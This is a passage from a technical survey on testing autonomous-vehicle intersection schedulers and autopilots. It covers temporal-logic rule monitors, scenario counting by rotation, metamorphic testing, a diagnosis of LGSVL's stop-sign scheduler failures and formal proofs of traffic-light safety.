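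If the same rules control the cars and check them, the check won't reveal a mistake in the rules. For example, these rules allow two cars from opposite directions to enter together even when one is turning left across the other's path. A monitor built from these rules would report no violation even if the cars collided.

Karimi and Duggirala acknowledge that watching simulated traffic isn't a rigorous enough test of their rules. They propose counting how often the program calls for a stop that the driver handbook doesn't require, and how often it misses one that the handbook does require. Lawyers, police and traffic engineers would decide what the handbook means. The program also assumes that cars follow their turn signals and never reverse inside the junction. Karimi and Duggirala suggest checking these assumptions and applying the rules only when the assumptions hold. Cases where they don't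 hold would then be a form of "not applicable".

*Traffic Scenario Logic* (Wang, Xu and Ji, 2025) uses a related solver that can also reason about time. The logic covers many kinds of urban road layout, but the paper uses it to generate test scenarios rather than to check runs.

### German rules on recorded traffic

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote five rules for intersections in Germany, based on traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentary and feedback from lawyers. They use *metric temporal logic*, which adds time limits to temporal operators, and their version can also refer to the past.

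Their stop-sign rule requires every vehicle to stop, which p1, p2 and p3 do not. Before a car passes the stop line, it must have stood still for 3 seconds with the line less than 1 metre ahead. "Standing still" means a speed of at most 0.1 metres per second, which allows for measurement errors. The rule depends only on what happened up to the moment the car passes the line, so the monitor can give a verdict at that moment.

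Under the right-of-way rules, a car that has to give way may still go first if it doesn't endanger the other car. It must not make the other car brake noticeably, and it must leave the area where their paths meet at least 1 second before the other car reaches it. If the other car goes first, the car giving way must wait half a second after that area is clear. None of the five rules depends on who arrived first. At an all-way stop, every road would have the same priority under this system, so a car would have to give way to one on its right that had stopped much later.

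Maierhofer and colleagues used an existing monitor called Hydra to check the rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. The recordings came from inD, a collection of drone footage of German intersections, and covered two junctions with traffic signs. The simulations came from SUMO, a traffic simulator, and included traffic lights and vehicles that behaved randomly.

| Rule | Traffic | Result |
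| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt at a stop sign | recorded | about 90% complied |
| Give way as the signs require | recorded | almost all complied |
| Give way to oncoming traffic when turning left | recorded and simulated | almost all complied |
| Stop at a red light, or at yellow if possible | simulated | about 18% violated the rule |

The figure for stop signs shows why "not applicable" matters. Roughly 10% of the recorded vehicles broke the rule, but most vehicles never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. Of those that did pass one, more than a fifth broke the rule. They typically rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it.

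High compliance in ordinary traffic is weak evidence that a monitor works, because a monitor that never reported anything would also show full compliance. Maierhofer and colleagues also wrote scenarios by hand for all five rules, including one where a car ignores another's priority and one where a car runs a red light. These scenarios are a better test because the tester knows the right answer in advance. Short runs like the six states above can serve the same purpose for p1, p2 and p3, with at least one run for each way of breaking each rule.

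Most of the simulated violations at traffic lights came from cars that stopped slightly too late. A pass-or-fail monitor treats these cars the same as a car that drives through at full speed. *Signal temporal logic*, which works with measured quantities such as distance and speed, can also express how badly a car broke a rule. In their survey of such methods, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) consider this useful for vague laws, such as a duty to keep a "sufficient" distance.

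*ScenicRules* (2026) also ranks the rules by importance. Each rule has a weight, and a run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. In one example, a run with a collision (weight 2³) and too little clearance on the right (weight 2⁰) has an error value of 9. If p1 had a weight of 4, p3 of 2 and p2 of 1, a run that broke p1 would have a higher error value than one that broke both ordering rules, p2 and p3. These scores can help a tester decide which failed runs to examine first, but the monitor should still report the verdict for each rule, since each broken rule indicates a different fault in the scheduler.

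## Choosing the traffic scenarios to simulate

A monitor checks only the runs it receives, so a tester has to decide what traffic to simulate. At a stop sign, most runs with cars driving around at random test very little, although they are the easiest to set up. By the earlier estimate, two given cars tie about once in 600 meetings, and a tie tests right-of-way only if their routes conflict. If two opposite cars each choose left, right or straight at random, one turns left while the other goes straight in 2 of the 9 combinations. A tie with those routes happens about once in 2,700 meetings. A four-way tie with one particular set of routes happens about once in 17 billion.

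Random runs can also pass by luck. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of two cars that approach a merge at the same speed and ignore each other. They collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same moment, so their starting distances from it must differ by at most 10 metres. If each car starts at a random distance of up to 200 metres, they avoid a collision about nine times in ten. Li and colleagues therefore want only tests that a car fails unless it changes its speed.

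### Counting the routes

Li and Wang choose scenarios systematically by separating routes from speeds. An *abstract scenario* is the set of routes the vehicles take through the junction. A *concrete scenario* adds each vehicle's starting distance and speed. They treat each junction separately because what a car does at one junction has little effect on what it does at the next.

The entrances of a four-way junction are numbered 0 to 3 counterclockwise, so each is on the right of the one before, and each exit has the same number as the entrance beside it. A car from entrance 0 leaves by exit 1 if it turns right, exit 2 if it goes straight and exit 3 if it turns left. For a car from any other entrance, the exit number increases by the entrance number, returning to 0 after 3. With one car at each entrance and no U-turns, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 abstract scenarios. Each is written as four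 letters, one per entrance in order, so SRRR means that the car at entrance 0 goes straight and the other three turn right.

Many of these scenarios differ only by a rotation. SRRR becomes RSRR after a quarter turn, with the same pattern of routes relative to one another. The rules for an all-way stop treat all entrances alike, so the two scenarios belong to the same class. To count the classes, first count how many scenarios each rotation leaves unchanged:

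| Rotation | Which scenarios stay the same | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All of them | 81 |
| Quarter turn | Those in which all four cars make the same move | 3 |
| Half turn | Those in which opposite cars make the same move | 9 |
| Three-quarter turn | Those in which all four cars make the same move | 3 |

The total is 96, and every class contributes exactly 4 to it. A class with four members contributes one for each, because only "no rotation" leaves them unchanged. A class with two members, such as RSRS and SRSR, contributes two for each, because a half turn also leaves them unchanged. SSSS is alone in its class and stays the same under all four rotations. The number of classes is therefore

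(81 + 3 + 9 + 3) / 4 = 24.

Three of them have one member, three have two and eighteen have four, which adds up to 81 again.

At a three-way junction, each car has two possible exits, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 abstract scenarios. Rotating the junction by zero places leaves all 8 unchanged, while rotating it by one or two places leaves unchanged only the 2 in which every car makes the same move. Averaging over the three rotations gives (8 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 4 classes of scenarios, where those in the same class differ only by rotation.

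Those four classes apply to a junction where three roads meet at equal angles. At a T-junction, the car on the stem has another road on its right, while one of the cars on the crossbar has none. The tie rule therefore affects the entrances differently, and a tester has to run all 8 scenarios. At a four-way junction where only two opposite roads have stop signs, a half turn is the only rotation that preserves the rules, which leaves (81 + 9) / 2 = 45 classes. Mirror images always count as different scenarios because reflection changes priority to the right into priority to the left.

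### Adding speeds and distances

For the stop-sign junction, Li and Wang combined abstract scenarios with five starting arrangements:

- all four cars 1 centimetre from their entrances, at rest
- all four 30 centimetres away, at rest
- all four 20 metres away, at rest
- all four 20 metres away, at 10 metres per second
- two neighbouring cars 30 centimetres away and the other two 20 metres away, all at rest.

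The first four arrangements are meant to produce four-way ties. Only the fifth can test the arrival-order rule, because it produces a tie between two neighbours, followed by two more arrivals.

The published results cover 8 of the 81 abstract scenarios (2 of the 24 classes) in 40 runs. In both classes three cars turn right, while the fourth goes straight in one and left in the other. Each scenario has only one pair of conflicting paths, where two cars merge into the same exit. Having so few conflicts doesn't matter for the one-vehicle rule, which ignores routes, but it would make these scenarios a weak test of the path-based rule. SSSS, in which neighbouring cars cross paths, would be a stronger test.

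If each car could independently have any of the four starts in the list (1 centimetre, 30 centimetres, 20 metres at rest, or 20 metres at speed), each abstract scenario would have 256 starting arrangements, making 20,736 concrete scenarios in total. Treating rotations as the same would still leave 5,226. So even a tester who covers every set of routes has to choose among the starting arrangements.

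The starting speed also has an upper limit, because the car must be able to stop before the line. A car that starts 5 metres from the line at 10 metres per second would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. If it overshoots, the cause is the test setup, not the scheduler. For a car that brakes at a constant b m/s², the highest safe starting speed at distance d is √(2bd). At 4 m/s², that is 12.6 metres per second from 20 metres away and 1.5 metres per second from 30 centimetres away.

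Li and Wang measured the highest safe speed for each distance in the simulator instead of using a formula, and required every car to start at or below that speed. The measurements applied to simulated cars, which could brake from 10 metres per second to a standstill in less than 3.5 metres. That requires a deceleration of more than 14 m/s², which Li and Wang call impossible in reality.

Even a slow car can't always stop before the line. LGSVL's controller begins every run by accelerating, so a stationary car 1 centimetre from the line crosses it. A tester should first simulate each starting position and speed with a single car set to stop, and discard any combination from which it can't.

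### Using rotation as a test

A tester can also find faults by rotating a whole scenario 90 degrees, keeping every car's distance, speed and move the same. The verdicts should not change. If they do, something in the system treats the entrances differently, and the tester knows there is a fault without knowing which verdict is right. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*, which means changing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output and checking that it does.

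In Li and Wang's runs with all cars 20 metres away, one of the four rotated scenarios in each class passed the one-vehicle rule and the other three failed. A tester who ran only the passing scenario from each class would have missed the fault. Testing one scenario per class avoids 57 of the 81 runs, but it assumes that rotated scenarios give the same result, which is what running the rotations is supposed to check. For a single junction, running all 81 is better.

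The comparison can't detect a mistake that the scheduler makes at every entrance, because all four verdicts will be identical and wrong, so the tester still needs the rules. It can also show a difference where there is no fault, if the rotation is incomplete. LGSVL breaks ties by creation order, so the tester has to rotate that order along with the cars. If a scheduler is designed to always let the north entrance go first in a four-way tie, a rotation will change the relative order in which the cars enter, so the tester should compare verdicts instead of entry order.

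Other changes that shouldn't matter can serve the same purpose. Li and colleagues tested LMDrive, an AI system that drives a car, at a merge. It merged ahead of a car approaching from 35 metres away. When they added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both, although the extra car should have made no difference.

### What the 81 scenarios leave out

Running all 81 abstract scenarios covers every combination of routes for four cars, one at each entrance. It omits several situations in which a scheduler could fail:

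- An entrance may be empty. Allowing "no car" as a fourth option gives 255 scenarios with at least one car, in 69 classes. Some of the added scenarios are important, because four tied cars always break the tie rule and a fair test of it needs three or fewer. Delaying one car has nearly the same effect.
- Cars may queue. With one car per road, nobody moves up from second place, so the scenarios can't show whether a scheduler wrongly counts time spent further back in the queue.
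- More cars may arrive late, while others are crossing. Starvation needs a steady supply of them, since a car that the scheduler passes over will eventually be the only one left if no more arrive.
- Roads may have several lanes. Two cars can then stop side by side on the same road, and neither the tie rule nor the definition of "on the right" covers them.
- A pedestrian may cross, or a car may break down at its entrance or inside the junction. These cases test whether the scheduler can hold cars back for longer than usual and whether it ever lets anyone pass a car that can't move.

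Testing all of these variations in each of the 81 scenarios would be wasteful, since most of the variations have little to do with the exact routes. A tester could, for example, add a queue to one road in only a handful of scenarios and check for starvation in a few runs of several simulated hours each.

### Four autopilots at critical starting positions

Li and Wang used round numbers for their distances. In a later study, *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Li, Sifakis and other members of the same group calculated which distances would be hardest for the car. They tested four open autopilots, programs that each drive one car without a central scheduler: Apollo, Autoware and the ones built into CARLA and LGSVL.

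Each test involved three vehicles. The tested car approached a zone where its path met that of another car with priority, and a third vehicle stood still on the far side. The tested car had to choose between waiting and going. To calculate when it could safely cross, Li and colleagues needed to know how quickly it accelerated and how far it took to stop. If it needs time T to get through the zone and leaves at speed V, it can go only if

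- the car with priority is at least (speed limit × T) from the zone, and
- the stationary vehicle is at least V's braking distance beyond the zone.

In the *critical* starting position, the other car and the stationary vehicle are both just far enough away for Apollo to cross safely. For example, Apollo takes about 5.4 seconds to cover the study's 24-metre zone from rest and reaches about 9.3 metres per second. With a speed limit of 80 km/h, the other car must be at least 120 metres away. Apollo needs about 16 metres to stop from that speed, so the stationary vehicle must be at least 16 metres beyond the zone.

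The tested car always started just far enough from the zone to stop before it, so a safe choice existed in each case and Li and colleagues could attribute any failure to the autopilot. The other two distances ranged from 0 to 320 metres, first in steps of 40 metres, then in smaller steps wherever the car's choice changed from waiting to going.

They covered four situations: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing a priority road at a yield sign, and crossing at traffic lights. They left four-way intersections and roundabouts for later work. Of 14,506 tests, 3,962 (27.3%) revealed a defect. The shares were as follows:

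| Situation | Apollo | Autoware | CARLA | LGSVL | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging | 0.8% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 31.5% | 16.7% |
| Changing lanes | 33.3% | 0% | 17.5% | 10.5% | 21.5% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 55.4% | 38.8% | 47.5% | 58.1% | 50.2% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 27.9% | 16.7% | 0% | 100% | 34.8% |

The tests cluster where failures are most likely, so these percentages aren't accident rates for ordinary driving. The zeros don't show good driving either. Autoware had no lane-change failures because it never changed lanes, and CARLA's autopilot was overcautious at traffic lights. Three-quarters of Apollo's lane-change failures were software failures rather than bad driving decisions.

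The crossings at yield signs are closest to an all-way stop, and the study applied the one-vehicle rule to the zone there. The autopilots broke this rule without causing an accident in 1,562 of 3,622 tests. Accidents occurred in 221 tests, so a tester looking only for collisions would have found about one in eight of the 1,819 defects.

Li and colleagues also found that a safe starting speed can depend on how the test begins. Apollo needs 20.4 metres to stop from 15 metres per second if it is already braking from 20, but 31.7 metres if the test starts it at 15, because its braking force builds up gradually. A tester therefore has to measure the braking distance from each starting speed.

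A scheduler has its own critical starts, near the point where a tie becomes an ordinary arrival. If two cars approach at 10 metres per second and brake in the same way, each extra metre of starting distance delays the stop by a tenth of a second. Suppose the scheduler begins a half-second time step when the first car stops. Starting the other car 4 metres further back should then produce a tie, but starting it 6 metres further back should not.

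### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Two more studies in 2025 extended the method to AI systems that use a single trained model for the whole driving task instead of separate modules. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. All four had safety problems, and the failures included accidents, traffic violations, wrong turns and leaving the road. They also criticise the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of autopilots, for counting accidents that the tested car couldn't have avoided.

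*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, the study with the merging example, combines the results for all eight autopilots. At crossings with yield signs, seven of them misjudged the change from waiting to going in 47.5% to 71.5% of tests. More troubling for testers, five of the eight sometimes passed a hard test and then failed an easier one, with the other vehicles further away. Li and colleagues conclude that testing only the hardest cases isn't enough for such systems.

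A test that starts partway through a successful run can still fail. In one run, CARLA's autopilot started at 5 metres per second, reached 6.3 metres per second after 2.7 metres, and crossed safely. When a new test began from exactly that point, with the other car where it had been, the autopilot accelerated less and the cars collided. A scheduler with simple fixed rules should be more consistent, but the cars that carry out its decisions may not be. Tests of the whole system should therefore include easy cases as well as ties and near-ties.

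### Searching for failures or drawing scenarios at random

A tester can have a program search for scenarios that cause problems instead of listing scenarios by hand. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents EVITA, which does this with a genetic algorithm. EVITA simulates ten random scenarios, then repeatedly combines and alters the best ones to make new scenarios. It favours scenarios that use few cars, differ from earlier scenarios, and often make cars change their plans because of one another or because of signs and lights.

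Cavaleri and colleagues tested EVITA on a simulated street in Sunnyvale, California, with one four-way intersection controlled by stop signs and another by traffic lights. Apollo drove all the cars, between two and five at a time. EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, while DoppelTest, an earlier search program, found 30 of 4 kinds. EVITA also found slightly more cases of cars failing to stop at stop signs. It doesn't check the order in which cars enter, so anyone using it to test a scheduler would have to add the monitor for the three rules.

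The number of accidents a search finds can be misleading. Li and colleagues cite a manual check of AV-Fuzzer, another search program, that attributed 151 of its 192 accidents to the scripted cars around the tested one. EVITA and DoppelTest avoid scripted cars by having the tested autopilot drive every car. However, another analysis found that 52 accidents from DoppelTest came from only four distinct scenarios.

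Probabilistic generators draw scenarios from ranges and probabilities that the tester sets. Li and Wang mention Scenic, a programming language for this purpose. If a tester asked for cars between 15 and 25 metres from the stop line, independent draws from that range would almost never give an exact tie, so the tester would have to specify equal distances.

Unlike listing or searching, drawing scenarios at random can estimate how often failures would occur in ordinary traffic. With *importance sampling*, the tester makes rare events more common in the simulation, then gives each one less weight to compensate. Suppose that two cars tie in one of every 600 ordinary runs, but the tester arranges a tie in half of the simulated runs. Each failure in a tie then counts as 1/300 of a failure. If the scheduler fails all 500 ties in 1,000 runs and nothing else, the estimated failure rate is 1 in 600,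 the same as the rate of ties in ordinary runs. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the assumed frequency of ties matches real roads.

Neither searching nor random sampling improves on running all 81 abstract scenarios for the routes at a single junction. Both methods are more useful for choosing starting distances, speeds and extra traffic, which have too many possibilities to list. A search for scheduler faults could favour runs in which cars stop at almost the same time or one car enters just as another leaves.

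## Reading the results: the test of the LGSVL simulator's scheduler

In Li and Wang's 40 runs at the four-way stop, LGSVL's scheduler failed the one-vehicle rule 35 times and the tie rule 40 times. It passed the arrival-order rule in all 8 runs where that rule applied. Most of the failures have little to do with the scheduler's decisions, so these totals make it look worse than it is.

In all eight abstract scenarios, three cars turn right and the fourth goes straight or turns left. The map had a speed limit of 11.2 metres per second (25 miles per hour), and Li and Wang used the gentlest of LGSVL's three settings for how sharply cars change speed. Each row of this table covers eight runs:

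| Start | p1 | p2 | p3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cars 1 cm from the entrance, at rest | 8 failed | 8 failed | not applicable |
| All cars 30 cm away, at rest | 8 failed | 8 failed | not applicable |
| All cars 20 m away, at rest | 2 passed, 6 failed | 8 failed | not applicable |
| All cars 20 m away, at 10 m/s | 2 passed, 6 failed | 8 failed | not applicable |
| Two neighbours 30 cm away, the others 20 m, at rest | 1 passed, 7 failed | 8 failed | 8 passed |
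| Total | 5 passed, 35 failed | 40 failed | 8 passed, 32 not applicable |

### Cars that could not stop

In the eight runs that began 1 centimetre from the line, the scheduler did not affect the outcome. LGSVL's controller begins every run by accelerating, so all four cars crossed the line and both p1 and p2 failed.

These runs also hide other faults. They would probably have failed even with a better controller, because p1 also failed in all eight runs that began 30 centimetres away, where the cars were able to stop.

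### A zone smaller than the junction

Li and Wang trace the other p1 failures to the zone the scheduler uses for the junction, which is smaller than the junction on the map. The scheduler sends in the next car once the previous one has left this zone. In one run, the car from entrance 0 had left the zone but had not yet reached its exit when the scheduler let in the car from entrance 1. The monitor uses the junction on the map, so it found two cars inside.

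The zone is also off-centre, which is why rotated copies of the same scenario got different verdicts. It reaches almost to exits 0 and 1 but stops well short of exits 2 and 3. When the scheduler sends in the next car, a car leaving by exit 0 or 1 is therefore nearly out of the junction, while one leaving by exit 2 or 3 still has some distance to go.

The verdicts can be worked out from this. Li and Wang describe a run in which the cars entered in the order 2, 3, 0, 1, starting with the one that turned left. LGSVL lets tied cars in by order of creation, so Li and Wang must have rotated that order along with the routes. If they did so throughout, the first three cars left by these exits:

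| Order of entry | Exits if the first car turns left | Exits if the first car goes straight | p1 from 20 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | fail |
| 1, 2, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | fail |
| 2, 3, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | pass |
| 3, 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | fail |

The fourth car's exit doesn't matter, because no car follows it. The third row is the only one in which the other three cars all leave by exit 0 or 1, and it contains the only passes. The position of the zone therefore explains all 16 verdicts from 20 metres.

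This explanation fits the 16 runs in which some or all cars started 30 centimetres away less well. The third rotation should have passed in four of them but passed in only one. Li and Wang attribute the failures with all cars at 30 centimetres to the zone, but the short distance itself probably matters too. Perhaps the initial acceleration carried a car slightly over the line before it stopped. A log of the cars' positions would show whether this happened.

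A tester could check the explanation on a scenario that Li and Wang's results don't include. If the cars enter in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, then p1 should pass only if car 0 turns right, car 1 turns left and car 2 goes straight or turns left. Car 3 can do anything. These conditions hold in 6 of the 81 scenarios, including RLSR. If RLSR failed from 20 metres, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

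### Where the zone probably comes from

A likely source of the results above is an intersection box that someone drew too small and off-centre. Each intersection has a box with adjustable "Trigger Bounds", and according to LGSVL Simulator's *Map Annotation*, a guide for people who prepare maps, the map maker should adjust the box until it covers the intersection. Anyone who imports a map from another format has to adjust the box by hand again.

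Nobody has confirmed that the scheduler's zone is this box. If it is, enlarging the box would fix the problem without changing the scheduler's program.

The guide may also answer the earlier question of how p1 could pass at all while other cars stood at their entrances. It tells map makers to begin the lanes inside an intersection after the stop line. A car that stops at the line is then slightly short of the junction, even though Li and Wang treat the stop sign and the entrance as the same point.

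### What the tie-rule failures mean

All four cars arrived together in 32 of the 40 runs. As shown earlier, every possible outcome of a four-way tie violates p2, so any scheduler would have failed these runs. They can't be used to judge how well LGSVL breaks ties.

The other eight runs do. In the one Li and Wang describe, the cars at entrances 0 and 1 stopped at the same time, and the car at entrance 1 had priority because it was on the right. LGSVL let the car at entrance 0 go first because it had created that car first.

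The cars at entrances 2 and 3 started at equal distances, so they presumably tied with each other a little later. A scheduler could have passed this run with the order 1, 0, 3, 2, which satisfies both p2 and p3, so this failure is a fault of the scheduler.

The eight failures are still not independent evidence, since all eight runs used the same kind of tie and the simulator apparently created the cars in the same order each time. If it had created the car at entrance 1 before the one at entrance 0, the same scheduler would have let the correct car go first, and a tester might have concluded that it followed the right-of-way rule. Each tie needs at least two runs, with the cars created in the opposite order in the second.

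The order of creation also affects how many priorities are broken in a four-way tie. Entering in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 breaks three of the four priorities, the most that any one-at-a-time order can break. The order 0, 3, 2, 1 breaks only one, and LGSVL would have used that order if Li and Wang had created the cars that way. So counting broken priorities can also mislead unless the tester varies the order of creation.

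### How much the arrival-order passes are worth

The eight passes of p3 are weaker evidence than they seem, because no run tested cars arriving only slightly apart. Two cars started 30 centimetres from the line and two started 20 metres away, so the two pairs probably arrived at least two seconds apart.

The way Li and Wang list the cars suggests that they also created the two near cars first. If so, the order of creation matched the order of arrival, and a scheduler that ignored arrivals and always let cars through in order of creation would have passed all eight runs.

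Li and Wang write that LGSVL's scheduler is designed to keep track of arrivals, so their conclusion that it works first in, first out is probably right. But a test should be able to support that conclusion without relying on the design. Such a test would need a run in which the car that the simulator created last reaches its stop sign first.

### Sorting the failures

The 35 failures of p1 and 40 failures of p2 make 75 in total:

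| Cause | p1 failures | p2 failures | Where the fault lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars 1 cm from the line could not stop | 8 | 8 | simulator |
| The scheduler's zone is smaller than the junction | 27 | 0 | scheduler, or the map it uses |
| All four cars tied | 0 | 24 | specification |
| Neighbouring cars tied and the left one went first | 0 | 8 | scheduler |

Only the last row indisputably shows a fault in the scheduler's decisions. The 27 failures in the second row include the three that the zone doesn't fully explain. Whether the rest count against the scheduler depends on which boundary is correct. If the zone is the box from LGSVL's map guide, it doesn't follow the guide's instruction to cover the intersection. The cars that shared the junction were not necessarily close together, since one was already leaving as the next entered.

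Li and Wang instead treat the failures in four-way ties as a deficiency of the scheduler, which ignores the priority rule. LGSVL does ignore the rule, as the eight runs with two-car ties show, but the four-way ties can't demonstrate this because the rule is impossible to obey in them.

The raw results are in Li and Wang's public code repository, *RvADS*. For each rule, they include the verdict and whether the rule's condition arose. These results show which tests were empty but not which were impossible, because the condition of p2 arises in a four-way tie as it does in any other tie. Identifying the impossible tests would also require recording the number of cars that tied.

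The repository also has results for a T-junction with stop signs. Three tied cars at a T-junction can obey p2 because one of them has no car on its right, so those runs should be a fairer test of the tie rule than most of the published ones.

### The impossible brakes

Li and Wang call the braking of more than 14 m/s² impossible. It is nearly one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, while an ordinary car on dry asphalt can brake at roughly 8 to 10 m/s². Such a car needs at least 5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, even if its brakes act at full force immediately.

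In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues give the formula behind this. LGSVL's deceleration at any moment is four times the current speed, so the stopping distance is a quarter of the initial speed:

| Speed (m/s) | LGSVL stops in | Apollo stops in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.3 m | 6.1 m |
| 10 | 2.5 m | 17.3 m |
| 20 | 5.0 m | 50.0 m |

Apollo never brakes harder than 6 m/s² and builds up its braking force gradually. In LGSVL, doubling the speed only doubles the stopping distance, whereas for a real car with steady braking it quadruples the distance.

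A car that obeys the formula exactly keeps slowing but never reaches zero speed, so the simulator has to treat some very low speed as a halt. From 10 metres per second, a car slows to 0.1 metres per second after 1.15 seconds and to 0.01 after 1.7 seconds, so the choice of threshold can shift the start of its waiting time by about half a second. The shift is the same for cars that approach identically, but the threshold could change which car starts waiting first when two cars approach differently and stop at nearly the same time.

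The strong brakes probably didn't change whether the cars in these runs could stop. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs to brake at only 2.5 m/s² to stop within 20 metres, and even Apollo would stop with nearly 3 metres to spare.

The acceleration could matter more. Li and colleagues measured LGSVL's cars going from rest to 16.6 m/s in 1.1 seconds, an average of 15.1 m/s². Suppose a departing car still has 3 metres to go when it leaves the scheduler's zone, and the next car is waiting 30 centimetres short of the zone's entrance.

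- With LGSVL's cars, the departing car travels at about 10 metres per second and needs 0.3 seconds to reach the exit. The next car starts at about 11 m/s² and enters after 0.23 seconds, so p1 fails.
- With ordinary cars that accelerate at 2 m/s², the departing car travels at about 7 metres per second and needs 0.43 seconds. The next car takes 0.55 seconds to reach the entrance, so p1 passes.

The scheduler and its zone are the same in both cases, so whether the scheduler passes the test can depend on how the simulated cars accelerate. Unrealistic cars can cause failures as well as hide them.

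### Diagnosing a failed verdict

A tester who gets a "fail" can narrow down the cause in the following steps:

1. Repeat the run without changing anything. LGSVL sets some of its driving parameters at random, though Li and colleagues made its behaviour repeatable by fixing the aggression setting at 1, the value used in the stop-sign test. AI drivers can vary more. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025), the autopilot LMDrive was tested five times from each start, and in several cases at a yield sign it got stuck in four runs but not in the fifth.
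2. Run each car alone from the same start and tell it to stop at the line. If it can't, the fault lies in the simulator or the starting position.
3. Find the first state in which the rule fails and the two cars involved. Note their positions, their waiting times and which of them the scheduler let in first.
4. Check whether any order of entry would have passed. Four cars that enter one at a time have only 24 possible orders, so a program can try them all. If none passes, the specification is at fault.
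5. Check the same recording again with the scheduler's own definitions of the junction and of a tie. If the failure disappears, the scheduler and the monitor define something differently, and the tester has to decide which definition is right.
6. Change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of creation or the entrance from which each car starts. If the verdict changes, this is a strong clue to the cause.
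7. If the failure survives all these checks, treat it as a fault in the scheduler's rules. Use the suspected fault to predict the verdict of a new run, then carry out that run.

For LGSVL, step 2 would catch the cars that started 1 centimetre from the line, step 4 the four-way ties, and step 5 most of the failures caused by the zone. The two-car ties would reach step 6, where reversing the order in which the cars are created shows how the scheduler breaks them.

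After repairing one fault, the tester should repeat the steps, because a run can have several faults. The tester should also use the steps to check any pass that looks suspicious. For example, steps 3 and 6 would show whether a pass of p3 depended on the order of creation.

### What became of the simulator

LG suspended active development of its LGSVL simulator (also known as the SVL Simulator) on 1 January 2022. It planned no bug fixes for that year and said it would not merge outside changes. Li and Wang presented their results in July 2023, so an official fix was unlikely.

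The source code remains public, and users had made more than 500 modifiable copies of the project by the time of LG's notice. But the last release needs an LG web service to download maps and vehicles and to start simulations. LG promised to try to keep its website running only until the end of June 2022 and had no plans to publish the service's code.

Volunteers began a replacement, *SORA SVL*, which runs on the user's computer. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that LG no longer supports its service and that researchers in several studies have used this replacement to keep the simulator usable. Another review, *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), lists LGSVL as discontinued.

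Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the stop-sign test. *TARGET* uses a fairly similar method. It derives 284 scenarios from 54 traffic rules and runs them in CARLA, LGSVL and a third simulator, and it found 610 violations, collisions and timeouts. But it tests seven systems that each drive a car, not the scheduler that decides which car goes next.

The 2024 study by Li and colleagues left out four-way intersections, but at yield signs LGSVL's car made the same kind of boundary error. In 270 of 960 tests it let the other car pass and avoided an accident, but it always waited inside the zone it was supposed to keep clear.

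Their published code includes maps and ready-configured autopilots, which could be a starting point for repeating the test. A fair test of the tie rule would need only 32 runs with one set of routes. Four pairs of neighbouring entrances, with two orders of creation each, give 8 runs, and four ways to choose three cars, with six orders each, give 24. A scheduler that follows the tie rule would pass all 32. One that goes by order of creation would pass only 8, four with two cars and four with three.

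## Proving or enforcing the rules instead of testing them

A scheduler that passes all 32 runs of the tie test could still fail a 33rd. Testing finds violations but can't show that there are none, because cars can approach a junction at any combination of distances and speeds. A proof can cover all of these combinations, but only for a mathematical model of the scheduler and the cars, so it misses any fault the model leaves out.

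Proofs about junctions usually start with exclusion, meaning that two vehicles never use the same space at the same time. Fewer deal with the order of entry or with progress, the liveness requirement that every waiting vehicle gets through.

### Two cars and a traffic light

In *Safe Intersections* (2011), Loos and Platzer proved that two cars on crossing lanes never collide if a traffic light obeys certain conditions. They model the intersection as a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, such as braking or changing the light. In the model, each lane has one car and one light, the cars and the crossing are points, and the cars and lights receive new information at least every ε seconds.

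A light can't safely turn red at any moment, because a car may be too close to stop. The model therefore lets a yellow light turn red only if the car has already passed it or is at a distance d from it such that

d > v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε).

Here v is the car's speed, B its braking deceleration and A its maximum acceleration. The formula describes the worst case, in which the car accelerates at A for ε seconds before the yellow light registers, and then brakes. Take a car at 10 metres per second, with A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and ε = 0.5 seconds. It travels 5.25 metres before it brakes, reaches 11 metres per second and needs another 12.1 metres to stop. The light may turn red only if the car is more than 17.35 metres away.

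The proof depends on an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every step. The invariant here is that whenever a light is red, its car either has passed the light or can still stop in time. KeYmaera, a program for proving theorems about hybrid systems, checked the argument. The proof for one car and one light took 4,142 steps, 9 of which people had to do by hand.

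With two cars, Loos and Platzer had to prove three statements. KeYmaera automatically proved that at least one light is always red. The other two statements, one for each car, are that the car is never at the crossing while its own light is red. Their proofs each had more than 170,000 nodes and needed 443 and 378 manual steps.

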